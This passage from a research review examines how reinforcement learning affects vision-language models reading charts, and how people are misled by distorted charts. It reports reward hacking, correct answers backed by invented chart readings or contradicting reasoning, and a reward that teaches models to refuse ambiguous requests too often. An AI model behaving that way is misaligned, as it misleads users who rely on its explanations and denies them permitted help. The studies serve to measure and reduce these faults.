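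It is unclear what caused the decline. These runs were longer than the earlier ones, but they also trained the visual encoder, which the earlier runs left unchanged, and used a different selection of problems and a different reward. The decline is statistically reliable in both runs, but it may be specific to this training setup.

The errors that training introduces can be consistent across models. Three small models trained for 100 steps on gray canvases each failed on 45 to 51 pairs that the untrained model had solved, and all three failed on 39 of the same pairs. When all three got the same image wrong, they gave the same wrong answer in 39 of 40 cases. The most common mistake was to answer 1 when the coordinate was −1, which on a chart of profits and losses would turn a loss into a profit. Models trained on real diagrams often made the same mistakes, so the gray canvases were not the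 cause.

### Tasks that a model cannot solve blind

Ye and colleagues argue that Geometry3K fails to teach models to look at the figure because they can earn reward without looking. To test this, they built a training set of 2,880 questions about plots with 8 or 12 labelled points. Half the questions describe a point and ask for its coordinate, and half ask which point fits a description. Without the images, an untrained 7-billion-parameter model answered correctly in 133 of 46,080 attempts.

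The training method was again standard GRPO, with half the reward for a correct answer and half for the required format. The test used more crowded plots, with 20 points. Accuracy at finding a described point and reading its coordinate rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 steps and 87.5% after 100. The proof about pairs does not apply to these accuracies, which are for individual questions, but Ye and colleagues checked directly whether the model depended on the image. When they replaced the test plots with gray canvases, the model always answered 0, which is never a correct coordinate in these plots, so it got none of 200 questions right.

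This time blind training did not help. Across four repetitions, 30 steps on real plots raised accuracy by 32 points on average, while 30 steps on gray canvases lowered it by three. A model that cannot see the plots is nearly always wrong, so almost every group of responses contains only wrong answers, and GRPO has little to learn from. The result therefore shows that the gain needed the images, but not whether the model improved because it learned to look at them or simply because it could earn reward.

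Another control does separate them. Ye and colleagues kept the images and the reward the same but added a caption to each question, written by a larger model that had seen the plot but not the question. The caption often contained the answer, and on plots with 8 points, the untrained model could answer 58% of the questions from a caption alone. By step 30, the model trained with captions was answering 97% to 99% of its training questions correctly, about the same as the model trained without them. On a test with images alone, however, the model trained with captions gained only 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 for the other model, so adding captions removed nearly two thirds of the gain.

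This is the most important result for chart training. Chart captions don't usually list every value, but a model that remembers the figures can also answer without looking at the chart.

The reward curve showed little sign of these differences. When the model trained on plots without captions, the reward passed 97% of its maximum by step 13, but accuracy on new plots kept rising until about step 75. The visual encoder stayed fixed throughout, so the language model was learning to make better use of the same image vectors.

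The new skill carried over to some other tasks. Pair accuracy rose from 76.8% to 94.8% on a separate set of twin plots with named points, but by only three to five percentage points on marked plots drawn in a different visual format. Training only on the constructed plots also lowered accuracy on a general collection of visual questions from 50.9% to 41.9%, mostly because of multiple-choice questions. A mixture of one third constructed plots and two thirds ordinary questions avoided this loss and still produced more than 80% of the gain on crowded plots.

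### When longer reasoning loses touch with the image

A model that can read an image may still rely on it less as it writes a long answer. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, studied this in three models trained to reason about images. They interrupted the reasoning at successive commas, full stops and line breaks and told the model to answer immediately. Accuracy rose, then levelled off. On HallusionBench and MMStar, two benchmarks that depend heavily on visual detail, it later fell more than two points below its peak.

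They also had GPT-5 sort the wrong answers of one of the models, Vision-R1, by main cause. It classed 55.23% as perception errors, such as misread charts, and 33.05% as logical errors. Most of the rest were knowledge errors. In more than half of the perception errors, or 32.35% of all errors, the model would have answered correctly if it had stopped earlier.

That number is too high, because it counts an error as avoidable if the model gave the right answer at any of many stopping points, and some of those answers will have been lucky. Stopping at a single fixed point avoided only 4.5% to 8.8% of the model's errors. Stopping early therefore helps little, although the pattern suggests that some misreadings happen late in the reasoning.

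One of their examples is a chart question, which Tian shows more fully in slides on the paper. The question asks for the total profit of the top three industries in America, and the correct answer is 20.5 million. The model listed the profits industry by industry, picked 7.4 for leisure, 7.2 for manufacturing and 8.1 for utilities, and added them to get 22.7. The addition is right, so the model must have used wrong values or chosen the wrong industries. When the researchers stopped the model after it had listed only the leisure figures, it answered 20.5.

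Tian uses the example to show that further reasoning can spoil a correct answer. It also shows that a correct answer can be weak evidence about the rationale. The interrupted response gave only one of the three profits needed, so its written reasoning could not have produced 20.5. The model may have read the other bars without writing down their values, or guessed. An answer reward would give the interrupted response full marks and the longer one none, although only the longer one shows where its total came from.

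Tian and colleagues attribute the decline to "visual forgetting". As a model writes each token, it gives a weight, called attention, to everything that came before, and the image's share shrinks as the response grows. Showing the image again at intervals raised final accuracy by about 1.5 points, which supports their explanation. But attention is an imperfect measure of how well a model uses an image. When they rewarded a model for attending to the image, its average accuracy rose only from 51.6% to 51.8%.

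This problem was present before reinforcement learning. Tian and colleagues also inserted true and false claims about the image at successive points in a model's reasoning and asked it to judge them. Before they had given it any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged the claims less accurately as its reasoning went on, and was close to chance by the end. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports that such training increases attention from reasoning tokens to the image. This is compatible with the result from Tian and colleagues, which compares points within a response rather than models before and after training. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* also finds that neither vision nor reasoning improves steadily from one stage of training to the next, even when benchmark scores do.

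### The missing experiment on charts

All the blind-training results above come from geometry problems and constructed coordinate plots. The plots resemble simple scatter charts, but they do not test whether a model notices that a bar chart's axis starts at 34 instead of 0. A search found no blind-training runs on chart questions.

The nearest available evidence comes from ViRL39K, a mixed collection of visual questions that includes some about charts. Ye and colleagues trained one version of the small model on it with real images and another with gray canvases, then tested each version with the kind of image it was trained on. Accuracy rose by 20.4 points with real images and by 14.9 points with gray canvases, but Ye and colleagues don't report the chart questions separately.

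The experiment would not be hard to run. *Bridging Visual Representation and Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2026) already trains models by reinforcement learning on 20,000 ChartQA questions, and researchers could repeat that kind of training with every chart replaced by a gray canvas.

Training without the images might help less with charts than with geometry. The text of a geometry problem often states some of the measurements, but a question about when opinions of Brazil's economy diverged most gives no values, so a model that can't see the chart would seldom earn the reward. However, much of the small BigCharts-R1 model's gain on ChartQA seems to come from learning to reason without losing the right answer, and a model might learn much of that without seeing any charts.

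## Right answers supported by invented readings

A model that can find an answer without the chart may still describe the chart. Dahiya and Saini measured how often a model's correct responses contain claims the chart does not support.

They define two sets of responses to a chart question. The answer-consistent set, R_QA, contains every response whose answer is right. The faithful set, R_F(E), contains every response whose claims all have support in the visual evidence, E. The responses that concern them are in the first set but not in the second:

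H(E) = R_QA \ R_F(E)

The response that measures the tax rise against gridlines the chart doesn't have, and arrives at 4.6, belongs to H(E).

Of the base model's correct responses, 87.1% fell into H(E). The test used 200 questions from ChartQAPro, and the model answered nearly all of them correctly, so the sampling error is about five points either way.

A response is in H(E) if it contains even one unsupported claim, so the figure does not mean that 87.1% of what the model wrote was false. Longer responses are more likely to contain such a claim. If responses each make 40 independent claims, and each claim has a 5% chance of lacking support, about 87% of the responses will contain at least one unsupported claim. Unsupported claims can also be true. For example, a model might correctly attribute a dip in a line to a recession that the chart does not mention.

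The training that cut the rate to 35.7% had two stages, one to make the model competent at the task and another to make its explanations faithful.

The 87.1% was measured on the model before this training, so it does not show that an answer reward caused the fault, but it suggests that one would have done little to fix it. When a model answers nearly every question correctly, most groups of sampled responses contain only right answers, and those groups give GRPO no training signal.

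### Inherited and training-made failures

An invented reading is inherited if the model already gave one on the same question before reinforcement learning, and training-made if the model's earlier response was sound. If most invented readings are inherited, the only problem with the answer reward is that it fails to remove them. If many are training-made, the reward is producing new ones, and more training could make the model's explanations worse.

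Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to tell the two apart. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward without doing the task that the reward is meant to measure. They started from versions of the open model Qwen3-VL that had already had supervised fine-tuning, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, and trained them further with several different rewards. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then judged whether each response was a case of hacking. They report two rates:

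hacking rate = share of all responses after reinforcement learning that the judge calls hacking

newly rewarded failure rate = the same share, but only among questions where the training reward scores the new response above the old one

When the newly rewarded failure rate is higher than the hacking rate, Yao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is creating failures. On safety questions, it was higher for both their smallest and their largest model.

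The two rates alone don't show that training created these failures, because neither measures whether the old response was sound. Suppose that after training, 40 of 100 responses are hacks, a hacking rate of 40%. The reward rose on 50 of the questions, and 25 of the new responses to those questions are hacks, so the newly rewarded failure rate is 50%. But the old responses to those 25 questions may also have been hacks that scored lower only because they were badly formatted. In that case, training created none of the 25 failures. The comparison does show that hacks are more common where the reward rose than across all responses, which is a useful warning about the reward.

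To find out what training created, researchers need a verdict on both responses to each question:

| Response before training | Sound after training | Invented reading after training |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Still sound | Training-made failure |
| Invented reading | Repaired | Inherited failure |

Training makes invented readings more common overall only if it creates more of them than it repairs.

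Yao and colleagues have better evidence from a separate comparison, in which the judge scored the old and new responses to each question from 0 to 10. After training with a crude reward on safety questions, the 2-billion-parameter model's average score fell by 0.98, and 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter model's new responses scored lower than its old ones. Training with that reward clearly made the models worse at the safety task.

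### From safety questions to charts

The highest hacking rate that Yao and colleagues report for their ordinary rewards, 48.1%, also comes from safety questions, in which the model receives an image and a request and must decide whether to answer or refuse. The smallest model had this rate on a test that included ambiguous requests. Its rate on clear-cut requests was 42.6%.

The "outcome-only" reward behind these figures was very different from a reward for a correct chart answer. The scoring program had a label marking each request as risky, benign or ambiguous, but it had no reference answer and did not use the image. For an ambiguous request, it gave 2 points for refusing and 0.5 for answering. A model trained this way learns to refuse too often. A chart reward that compares a number with a stored answer gives no points for refusing, so the 48.1% is weak evidence of how often chart training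 produces invented readings.

Yao and colleagues ran a smaller set of experiments on charts. When they rewarded format alone, the reward rose 4.7 times while accuracy rose only 1.1 times, and the judge's scores for the new responses declined relative to the old ones. A rising reward is therefore poor evidence that a model is getting better at reading charts. But this was an extreme case, since the chart recipes described earlier all reward the answer as well. When the reward in these experiments also depended on the answer, accuracy rose more than four times as much per unit of reward.

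With an answer-aware reward, the hacking rate on charts was 10.0%. It fell to 8.5% when a vision-language model also judged, during training, whether the image supported each response's claims. This small drop would amount to about five responses on a test of 320 questions, the size of the smaller safety test.

Qwen3-VL-235B was the judge in training and also scored the results. (According to one appendix, this judge was not used in training, but that can be true only of the safety questions.) It would miss the same things in the final test that it missed in training. The lower rate could mean that the trained model invented less, or that it got better at passing this judge's checks.

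It is also unclear whether these rates count invented readings. The judging instructions that Yao and colleagues publish are for safety questions. They define hacking as giving irrelevant answers, refusing unnecessarily, or being too cautious to be helpful, and do not mention made-up values. Under those instructions, a response that answers 4.6 by citing gridlines the tax chart does not have could easily pass. The 10.0% is therefore not comparable with the 87.1% from Dahiya and Saini. Yao and colleagues say their validation on chart reasoning is ongoing.

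They also conclude that checking visual evidence helps only when the checker is reliable. A keyword checker raised the smallest model's hacking rate from 25.5% to 27.7%, whereas the model judge lowered it. This is plausible, but the keyword result comes from safety questions and the model judge's result from charts, so the task changed along with the checker.

### Reasoning that contradicts the answer

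Cleaner evidence of failures caused by training comes from outside charts. In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on a mix of visual questions with an ordinary reward for correct answers. They tested it before and after training on 2,500 questions, 500 from each of five benchmarks, most of them about mathematics. They used a judge model to assess whether the reasoning in each response supported the final answer. In one failing response, the reasoning arrives at X = −11, but the final answer is 10, which is correct.

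| Share of responses | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 49.0 | 53.6 |
| Correct answer that the reasoning supports | 47.3 | 47.4 |
| Correct answer that the reasoning does not support | 1.7 | 6.2 |

The figures are percentages, and the last row is the difference between the two above it. Nearly all of the net gain in accuracy came from correct answers that the model's reasoning did not support. These unsupported answers also grew as a share of all correct answers, from about 3.5% to 11.6%, so their increase was not just a side effect of the model getting more answers right.

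The rate of correct answers with supporting reasoning rose to about 51% after 20 to 30 training steps, then fell back to its starting level by step 140. Ordinary accuracy improved over the same period, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have had no reason to stop training.

Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, followed such contradictions during training. (The name is short for Consistency-Oriented Reasoning Alignment, their method for reducing them.) They used GRPO to train four Qwen models on spatial questions, mathematics and visual puzzles, and collected about 719,000 responses from early, middle and late in the training runs. GPT-5 extracted the conclusion of the reasoning and the final answer from each response and compared them. This gave an inconsistency rate:

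inconsistency rate = inconsistent responses / all valid responses

Responses whose reasoning disagreed with their answer persisted throughout training and often became more common. They were rarer on spatial questions, where the answer is often visible, than on mathematics and puzzles, which take more steps. In these responses, the answer was right more often than the reasoning.

In one example, a model is asked whether a traffic cone or a trailer is closer to the camera. It reasons that the trailer looks larger and concludes that "the trailer is closer to the camera", but then answers that the cone is closer. The answer is correct and earns full reward. On one set of puzzles, 12.9% of the trained 7-billion-parameter model's responses had inconsistent reasoning and a right answer, while only 3.6% had inconsistent reasoning and a wrong answer.

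Cao and colleagues count a response as inconsistent when its reasoning never reaches a conclusion, as well as when it contains a contradiction. On the same puzzles, the oldest and smallest model had an inconsistency rate of 100% although it got 51% of the answers right. They suggest that small models may write incomplete or empty reasoning. Their comparison starts early in training rather than before it, so the results from Jia and colleagues are better evidence that the reward causes the problem. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) reports the same pattern on multiple-choice questions about videos and mathematics, where GRPO raised accuracy but weakened the agreement between reasoning and answer.

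### Agreement is not accuracy

All these studies test whether the reasoning agrees with the answer, but an invented reading can agree with it too. In the response with the made-up gridlines, the model calculates a rise of 4.6 points and answers 4.6, so the response would pass a consistency check.

Another example from Cao and colleagues shows that reasoning can agree with a model's answer and still be unsound. After they added a reward for consistency, the model's reasoning concluded that the traffic cone was closer, which matched its answer. But the model based this partly on the cone's size, although it had just described the cone as looking smaller than the trailer, and looking small is not a reason to think that something is near.

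*Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) uses one judge to check whether a model's reasoning leads to its answer and another, which sees the image, to check whether each sentence about the image is accurate. The researchers applied both checks to a model they had trained on spatial questions with rewards for answer and format. The reasoning contradicted the answer in about a quarter of the model's responses, and over a quarter of its sentences about the image were inaccurate. Training had raised the model's answer accuracy by only one percentage point, from 64.2% to 65.2%. Both fault rates describe the model after training, so they don't show how much of the problem existed before.

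Inaccurate claims about a chart are more dangerous to readers than reasoning that contradicts the answer. Anyone who reads the whole response can see that the reasoning ends in 5.6 but the answer is 4.6. They can discover that the gridlines are invented only by looking at the chart, and many people ask a model about a chart to avoid doing that.

The most direct evidence that an answer reward makes invented claims more common comes from text. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) studies small models on open-book questions, which the models answer from material they are given. Training with GRPO and an outcome reward increased unfaithful reasoning behind correct answers. As in chart question answering, the model has the evidence in front of it, but reading a passage does not involve estimating the height of a bar. Researchers could test for the same effect on charts by applying Dahiya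 and Saini's measure to one model before and after training with an answer reward alone.

### False captions and planted reasoning

Another way to test whether a model's reasoning affects its answer is to interfere with the reasoning. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) did this in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, using simple questions about counting and spatial relations, mostly in photographs. If a question asked how many chairs were in a picture, they might add a false caption, "This is an image with five chairs." In another condition, they wrote the same false claim into the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue.

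The researchers tested five open models that others had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B by reinforcement learning. Both kinds of false text substantially reduced accuracy. Much of the loss disappeared when they added a few words of doubt, such as "but I could be wrong" after the caption. The models could often still find the right answer, but they relied too heavily on the false text.

Some models stayed accurate even when researchers planted false reasoning in their responses, but many of their correct answers followed reasoning that pointed to a different answer. The models that best resisted the false text were also the most inconsistent, even on unaltered questions. They seem to have resisted it by giving answers that did not depend on what they had written. Two others, Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker, more often followed the planted reasoning to a wrong answer, which made them more consistent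 but less accurate.

A faithful response would point out that the false claim conflicts with the image and then answer from the image. Three closed models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, came closer to this. They lost less accuracy, and their reasoning matched their answers much more often. They still made mistakes, and one reinterpreted a cooler as a "bucket" to fit a false caption. Zhao and colleagues could not write directly into these models' reasoning, so they used the prompt to tell the models to begin with the false claim, which makes the comparison less exact. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them.

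To see what reinforcement learning changes, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO, rewarding correct answers and, to a small extent, format. As training went on, the model got better at reaching the right answer, even when they planted false reasoning in its response. But its reasoning often became less consistent with its answer, including on unaltered questions.

The researchers then added captions or opening lines of reasoning, some true and some false, to about 40% of the spatial and counting questions in training. This made the model much more resistant to false captions, but it helped less with planted reasoning and did not stop the decline in consistency between the model's reasoning and its answers. Giving credit only when an answer was both right and consistent with the reasoning kept the two in agreement. When the researchers combined this with the altered questions,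 however, training tended to collapse into a shortcut in which the model followed the true captions and reasoning.

The direction of these results is more certain than their size. Zhao and colleagues report that repeated runs with different random seeds varied strikingly, sometimes more than runs with different training data did. Their consistency scores can't be compared with those from Cao and colleagues, because Zhao and colleagues count a response with no reasoning as consistent, while Cao and colleagues count one with no conclusion as inconsistent. Within Zhao and colleagues' study, the scores don't depend much on the choice of judge, since three judge models all agreed on 89% to 94% of the responses.

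### Does a rationale have to record the computation?

A defender of answer rewards could reply that these studies expect too much of a rationale, because the network computes its answer in internal vectors and the text is another output, not a record of that computation. Some evidence supports this view. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) reports that more accurate written descriptions of an image did not lead to more accurate answers, which suggests that the answers did not depend much on the descriptions. *Journey Before Destination*, by Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, gives examples of reasoning that misdescribes an image but reaches the right answer, and an example of the reverse. Zhao and colleagues themselves suggest that under reinforcement learning the rationale becomes an "extra degree of freedom", which the model can reshape to earn reward while the real decision happens elsewhere.

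The reply is partly right. A mathematician may guess a result and prove it later. The proof doesn't show how the mathematician arrived at the result, but it is still a good reason to believe the result because readers can check each step. In the same way, "The labels read 35% and 39.6%, so the rise is 4.6 points" supports its answer well even if the model remembered the tax rates instead of reading them, because the reader can look at the labels and do the subtraction.

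But invented gridlines fail this standard too, because a reader who checks the chart will not find them. They also mislead anyone who relies on them without checking, even if the rationale was never meant to record the model's computation.

If the reply is right that a rationale need not reflect how the model reached its answer, careful-looking steps are also weak evidence that the model read the chart carefully. Readers then have to check the steps against the chart, which takes much of the effort the model was supposed to save.

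Developers could hide the rationale and show only the answer. Users would no longer see the invented readings, but they would also lose any true statements they could have checked. Hiding the rationale would not help when someone asks a model to describe or explain a chart, because the description is the whole response and there is no short final answer for a program to compare with a stored one.

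## How people misread charts, even when they read the numbers correctly

The best evidence about false impressions comes from experiments in which people looked at charts themselves rather than reading a model's description of one. Many used charts with a truncated axis (a value axis that starts above zero), like the Fox tax chart.

### The lie factor

In the 1980s the statistician Edward Tufte proposed a measure of how far a drawing exaggerates its data, which he called the lie factor:

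lie factor = relative change in the drawing / relative change in the data

A lie factor of 1 means the drawing shows the change in proportion to the data. A higher value means the drawing exaggerates the change, and a lower value means it understates the change.

Suppose a chart shows two values, v₁ and v₂, as bars on an axis that starts at b. The heights of the bars are v₁ − b and v₂ − b, so the relative change in height is (v₂ − v₁) / (v₁ − b). The relative change in the data is (v₂ − v₁) / v₁. Dividing the first by the second gives

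lie factor = v₁ / (v₁ − b)

The second value cancels out, so the exaggeration depends only on how close the axis starts to the first value. If the tax chart's axis starts at 34, the lie factor is 35 / (35 − 34) = 35. The bar grows by 460% while the tax rate grows by about 13%. If the axis started at 30, the lie factor would be 7.

A lie factor of 35 does not mean that viewers think the rise is 35 times as large as it is. The measure also depends on the direction of the comparison. If the same two bars showed a cut from 39.6% to 35%, the lie factor would be 39.6 / 5.6, or about 7. Only experiments can show how much the exaggeration affects people's judgments.

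### Accurate readings and exaggerated differences

Correll and colleagues ran three such experiments online. In the first, 40 people each saw 48 bar and line charts that showed two or three values as percentages. The axis started at 0, 25 or 50. They rated on a five-point scale how different the first and last values were, or how quickly the values were changing.

The higher the axis started, the more severe the change seemed. Starting it at 25 instead of 0 raised the average severity rating by 0.36 points. Line charts exaggerated the change about as much as bar charts. Nearly everyone could tell whether the values were rising or falling, and 31 of the 40 participants correctly answered a separate question testing whether people notice a truncated axis.

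The second experiment, with 32 people, tested two designs that make the truncation visible. One put a break in the axis and the bars, and the other made the bars fade out at the bottom. Neither reliably lowered the ratings, and a visible break clearly did not solve the problem. A small benefit remains possible, because the overall difference between designs was right at the usual cut-off for statistical significance.

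Participants might simply have ignored the numbers on the axis. To test this, Correll and colleagues made the 25 people in the third experiment type in the values of the first and last bars before rating the change. Truncation did not make their estimates of the change any less accurate, but they still rated the change as more severe when the axis started higher. Their readings of individual values were less accurate only when the axis started at 25, which some participants found awkward. (Halfway up such an axis is 62.5.)

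People can therefore read a number correctly and still get the wrong impression from a chart. Checking these participants' estimates of the change, as a chart reward checks a model's answer, would not have revealed that the truncated charts affected them.

The experiments cannot show which ratings were right, but people rated the same data differently depending on where the axis started. The charts also gave participants little context for judging whether a rise of 12.5 points was important. People who know how much tax rates normally change might resist the exaggeration better.

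Knowledge of charts offers limited protection. *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Restrepo and Stanley, 2019) reports five studies in which 83.5% of participants saw differences as larger when the axis was truncated. If that figure includes everyone who gave truncated charts a higher average rating, about half would have qualified by chance, far fewer than 83.5%. The effect persisted after the researchers taught viewers about truncated axes, and graph literacy scores did not predict how strongly it affected people. PhD students in quantitative fields were also susceptible. They resisted slightly better than PhD students in the humanities, but only when nobody had warned either group.

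### Distortions that reverse the message

A truncated axis usually preserves the direction of a change, but other distortions can make a rise look like a fall. In 2014 Reuters published a chart of gun deaths in Florida with the value axis upside down, so higher numbers appeared lower on the page. Deaths seemed to drop sharply after the state's 2005 "stand your ground" law, although they had risen.

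Pandey, Rall and colleagues (2015) tested four distortions in an early crowdsourced study, *How Deceptive are Deceptive Visualizations?* An inverted axis reverses a chart's message. A truncated axis, a stretched or squashed chart, and the use of areas to show quantities change the apparent size of an effect. People rated differences between bars as greater when the axis did not start at zero.

A later study, *Various Misleading Visual Features in Misleading Graphs* (Rho, Rau and colleagues, 2024), compared 14 distortions. It analysed the answers of 68 American undergraduates to questions about 112 charts. The charts came in pairs with the same data and the same question, but only one chart in each pair was distorted. Participants were told to work quickly, as they might when scrolling through social media. The table gives average accuracy for nine of the 14 distortions.

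| Distortion | Accuracy without it (%) | Accuracy with it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Line chart with uneven time intervals | 95.2 | 8.0 |
| Line chart with two different value axes | 80.8 | 16.1 |
| Line chart with inverted value axis | 97.0 | 16.5 |
| Pie chart with 3D effect | 74.6 | 21.3 |
| Scatter plot with reversed horizontal axis | 97.7 | 26.8 |
| Line chart with truncated axis | 87.8 | 59.1 |
| Bar chart with truncated axis | 86.7 | 61.0 |
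| Bar chart with pictures as bars | 95.5 | 91.5 |
| Bar chart with axis extended far above the data | 90.4 | 92.2 |

Rho and colleagues suggest that readers rely heavily on the convention that values increase steadily from bottom to top and from left to right. When a chart breaks that convention, readers often miss the change and read the chart as if it followed the convention.

They call the effect of truncation negligible, which is hard to reconcile with a 26-point drop in accuracy for bar charts. They base this on a statistical model that estimated an odds ratio of 1.44 for truncated bars, meaning the odds of a right answer were 1.44 times as high without the truncation as with it. The accuracies in the table imply an odds ratio of about 4.2, which would be a medium effect on the scale they use.

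Their scoring also counts moderately exaggerated answers as correct. For questions about comparing two bars, they set the cutoff for a correct answer at the geometric mean of the true answer and the answer a person would get by comparing the bars' heights. On the tax chart, the true ratio is 1.13 and the ratio of the heights is 5.6, so the cutoff would be about 2.5. Someone who thought the tax rate had doubled would be marked correct.

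The comparison between distortions is rougher than it looks in the table, because the question formats also differed. Participants typed in a number for the truncated charts, ranked the slices of the pie charts, and chose from a list for most of the others. But the drops of 80 points or more are too large for question format alone to explain.

### How visualization literacy tests work

A visualization literacy test is a standard set of questions that measures how well someone reads charts. *Measuring and predicting variation in the difficulty of questions about data visualizations* (2025) pools 230 questions from five such tests, including the Visualization Literacy Assessment Test (VLAT) and the newer Critical Thinking Assessment for Literacy in Visualizations (CALVI).

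VLAT has 53 multiple-choice questions on 12 types of chart, including bar charts, line charts, maps and treemaps. The questions cover eight tasks, such as reading a value, finding the highest one, comparing two values and identifying a trend. Ge, Cui and Kay point out in *CALVI* that VLAT assumes every chart is correct. It therefore can't show whether someone who reads ordinary charts well would still be misled by the Fox chart.

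Ge and colleagues built CALVI around misleaders, design choices in a chart that can lead readers to conclusions the data do not support. They collected misleaders from two earlier surveys and settled on 11, including truncated or inverted axes, missing data and cherry-picked time periods. They combined these with nine chart types and wrote 128 candidate questions, then cut them to 52 by removing near-duplicates and designs people would rarely see in real life. The topics are fictional, so people can't answer from what they already know.

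Each misleading question has at least one correct answer and at least one trap answer, the wrong option a reader would choose by trusting the chart's misleading shape. One chart shows the price of a water bottle in two stores, on an axis that runs from $34 to $40. The question asks for store A's price as a proportion of store B's, and the options are 17%, 25%, 50% and 90%. Both prices lie between $34 and $40, so the cheaper one must be at least 85% of the other, and only 90% can be right. A reader who compares the bars' heights will pick a much lower figure.

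Another question shows a country's income per person on an axis with uneven intervals. The first two stand for $10,000 each and the later ones for $1,000 to $3,000. Income rose by about $20,000 from 2000 to 2003 and by about $6,000 from 2005 to 2008, but the second rise looks larger on the chart.

To check that people were falling for the misleaders rather than just making mistakes, Ge and colleagues computed a score for each question:

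trap score = share of wrong answers that are traps / share expected from random wrong answers

Suppose a question has one trap and one other wrong option, and 80 of 100 wrong answers are traps. The trap score is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. A score above 1 is evidence that the misleader itself caused errors. CALVI has 45 misleading questions, chosen from 52 using this score, ratings from five experts and other checks. It also has 15 ordinary questions about well-made charts. Each person answers all 15 ordinary questions, mixed with 15 misleading ones drawn at random.

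In the trial of the 52 questions, 497 people in the United States averaged 80% on the ordinary questions and 39% on the misleading ones. Scores on the misleading questions ranged from zero to 93%. People who did well on one kind tended to do well on the other (correlation 0.63).

The 41-point gap is a little hard to interpret, because most but not all of the ordinary questions were misleading ones with the misleading feature removed. Some people also lost marks for trusting the numbers over the picture. In one pie chart, a brand's market share is labeled 40%, but its slice fills more than half the circle. When asked whether the brand had more than half the market, 86 of 124 people went by the label and answered no, and only 22 went by the slice and answered yes. Ge and colleagues count both answers as wrong, because the contradiction makes the chart unreliable and the correct answer is that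 it's impossible to tell. That scoring is defensible, but it marks 86 people wrong who were not fooled by the misleading slice.

Both tests are long, so Cui, Ge and colleagues made shorter versions in *Adaptive Assessment of Visualization Literacy*, with questions chosen to suit each test taker. They reduced VLAT to 27 questions and CALVI to 15, of which 11 are misleading.

Researchers now give these tests to vision-language models too, so it matters what a correct answer shows. Ge and colleagues stress that a chart misleads only in relation to a task. An inverted axis can trick someone asked about a trend, but not someone asked for a single year's value who looks it up on the axis. A model could therefore answer many questions about distorted charts correctly without having to notice the distortion.

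Even a right answer to a well-chosen question shows only that the person avoided a misreading. Someone who works out that the cheaper bottle costs 90% as much as the other may still feel that the gap is large. Similarly, participants in the third experiment by Correll and colleagues rated changes as more severe even though they had read them correctly. Neither VLAT nor CALVI measures that kind of false impression.

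### The dispute over truncated axes

If truncation exaggerates differences, the obvious remedy is to start every axis at zero, as Darrell Huff recommended for all charts of positive values. A post from Tableau (2020), a maker of charting software, calls people who hold this view "Anathemists" and those who apply the rule to bars but not to lines "Line Chart Exceptionists".

In the first experiment by Correll and colleagues, truncating the axis exaggerated changes just as much in line charts as in bar charts. Some people argue that line charts should be treated differently because a bar shows a value by its length, which truncation distorts, while a line shows it by position, which truncation leaves intact. The result supports critics of this argument, who reply that people also judge points on a line by their distance from the bottom of the chart.

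A better argument for truncation is that small changes can matter. The warming trend, for example, disappears when the axis starts at zero. Correll and colleagues also cite stock prices, where a small movement can mean an enormous gain or loss.

The lie factor is also flawed for temperatures, because it changes with the unit. If two bars show a rise from 50°F to 59°F on an axis that starts at 41°F, the second bar is twice as tall as the first, but the temperature has risen by only 18%, so the lie factor is 5.6. In Celsius, the same drawing shows a rise from 10 to 15 degrees on an axis that starts at 5. The rise is now 50% and the lie factor is 2. Zero is an arbitrary point on both scales, so neither percentage means much, and the lie factor does not measure how misleading the chart is. It does make sense for a tax rate, because a rate of zero means no tax.

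Long and Kay (2024), in *To Cut or Not To Cut?*, re-examined the rule for bar charts by asking which comparisons truncation damages. Their charts used pairs of bars to show a company's profits in 2020 and 2021 for each of six months. Truncation enlarges all the gaps between bars by the same factor, so the largest gap in the data is always the largest on the page. But truncation can make the smaller of two percentage changes look larger.

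For example, suppose profits for April rise from 60 to 84 and profits for May from 40 to 52. April has the larger percentage rise, 40% against 30%. If the axis starts at 10, the second April bar is 48% taller than the first and the second May bar 40% taller, so April still looks as if it grew more. If the axis starts at 30, the figures are 80% and 120%, and May looks as if it grew more. For two months A and B with first values A₁ and B₁ and rises ΔA and ΔB, the order switches when the axis starts at

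(ΔA × B₁ − ΔB × A₁) / (ΔA − ΔB)

which is 20 in this example.

Long and Kay tested 122 people, each on one of four tasks. Those who compared gaps did equally well with and without truncation. Those who compared percentage changes did about as well as usual when truncation preserved the order of the changes, but their chance of a right answer fell by about 12.5 percentage points when it reversed the order. For people who estimated a single gap, truncation that reversed the order of the percentage changes added an average error of only about 0.6 units on a scale of 100. The results for people who estimated a ratio were inconclusive, though their errors may have been slightly larger with truncation.

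These results fit well with the third experiment by Correll and colleagues, in which people estimated changes accurately despite truncation. But they do not show that truncation is harmless, because Long and Kay measured only numerical judgements and gave participants practice with feedback first. The Fox chart would also pass their test of whether truncation preserves the order, however close to 35 the axis started, because it has only one pair of bars and so no second percentage change to compare.

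Long and Kay suggest truncating an axis only when the designer knows what readers will use the chart for. Otherwise, they consider a fixed truncated axis in a static chart probably inappropriate. The designer of a television chart usually doesn't know, since some viewers will want to see how many points the rate rose and others how much heavier the tax will be.

### Well-made charts and bad conclusions

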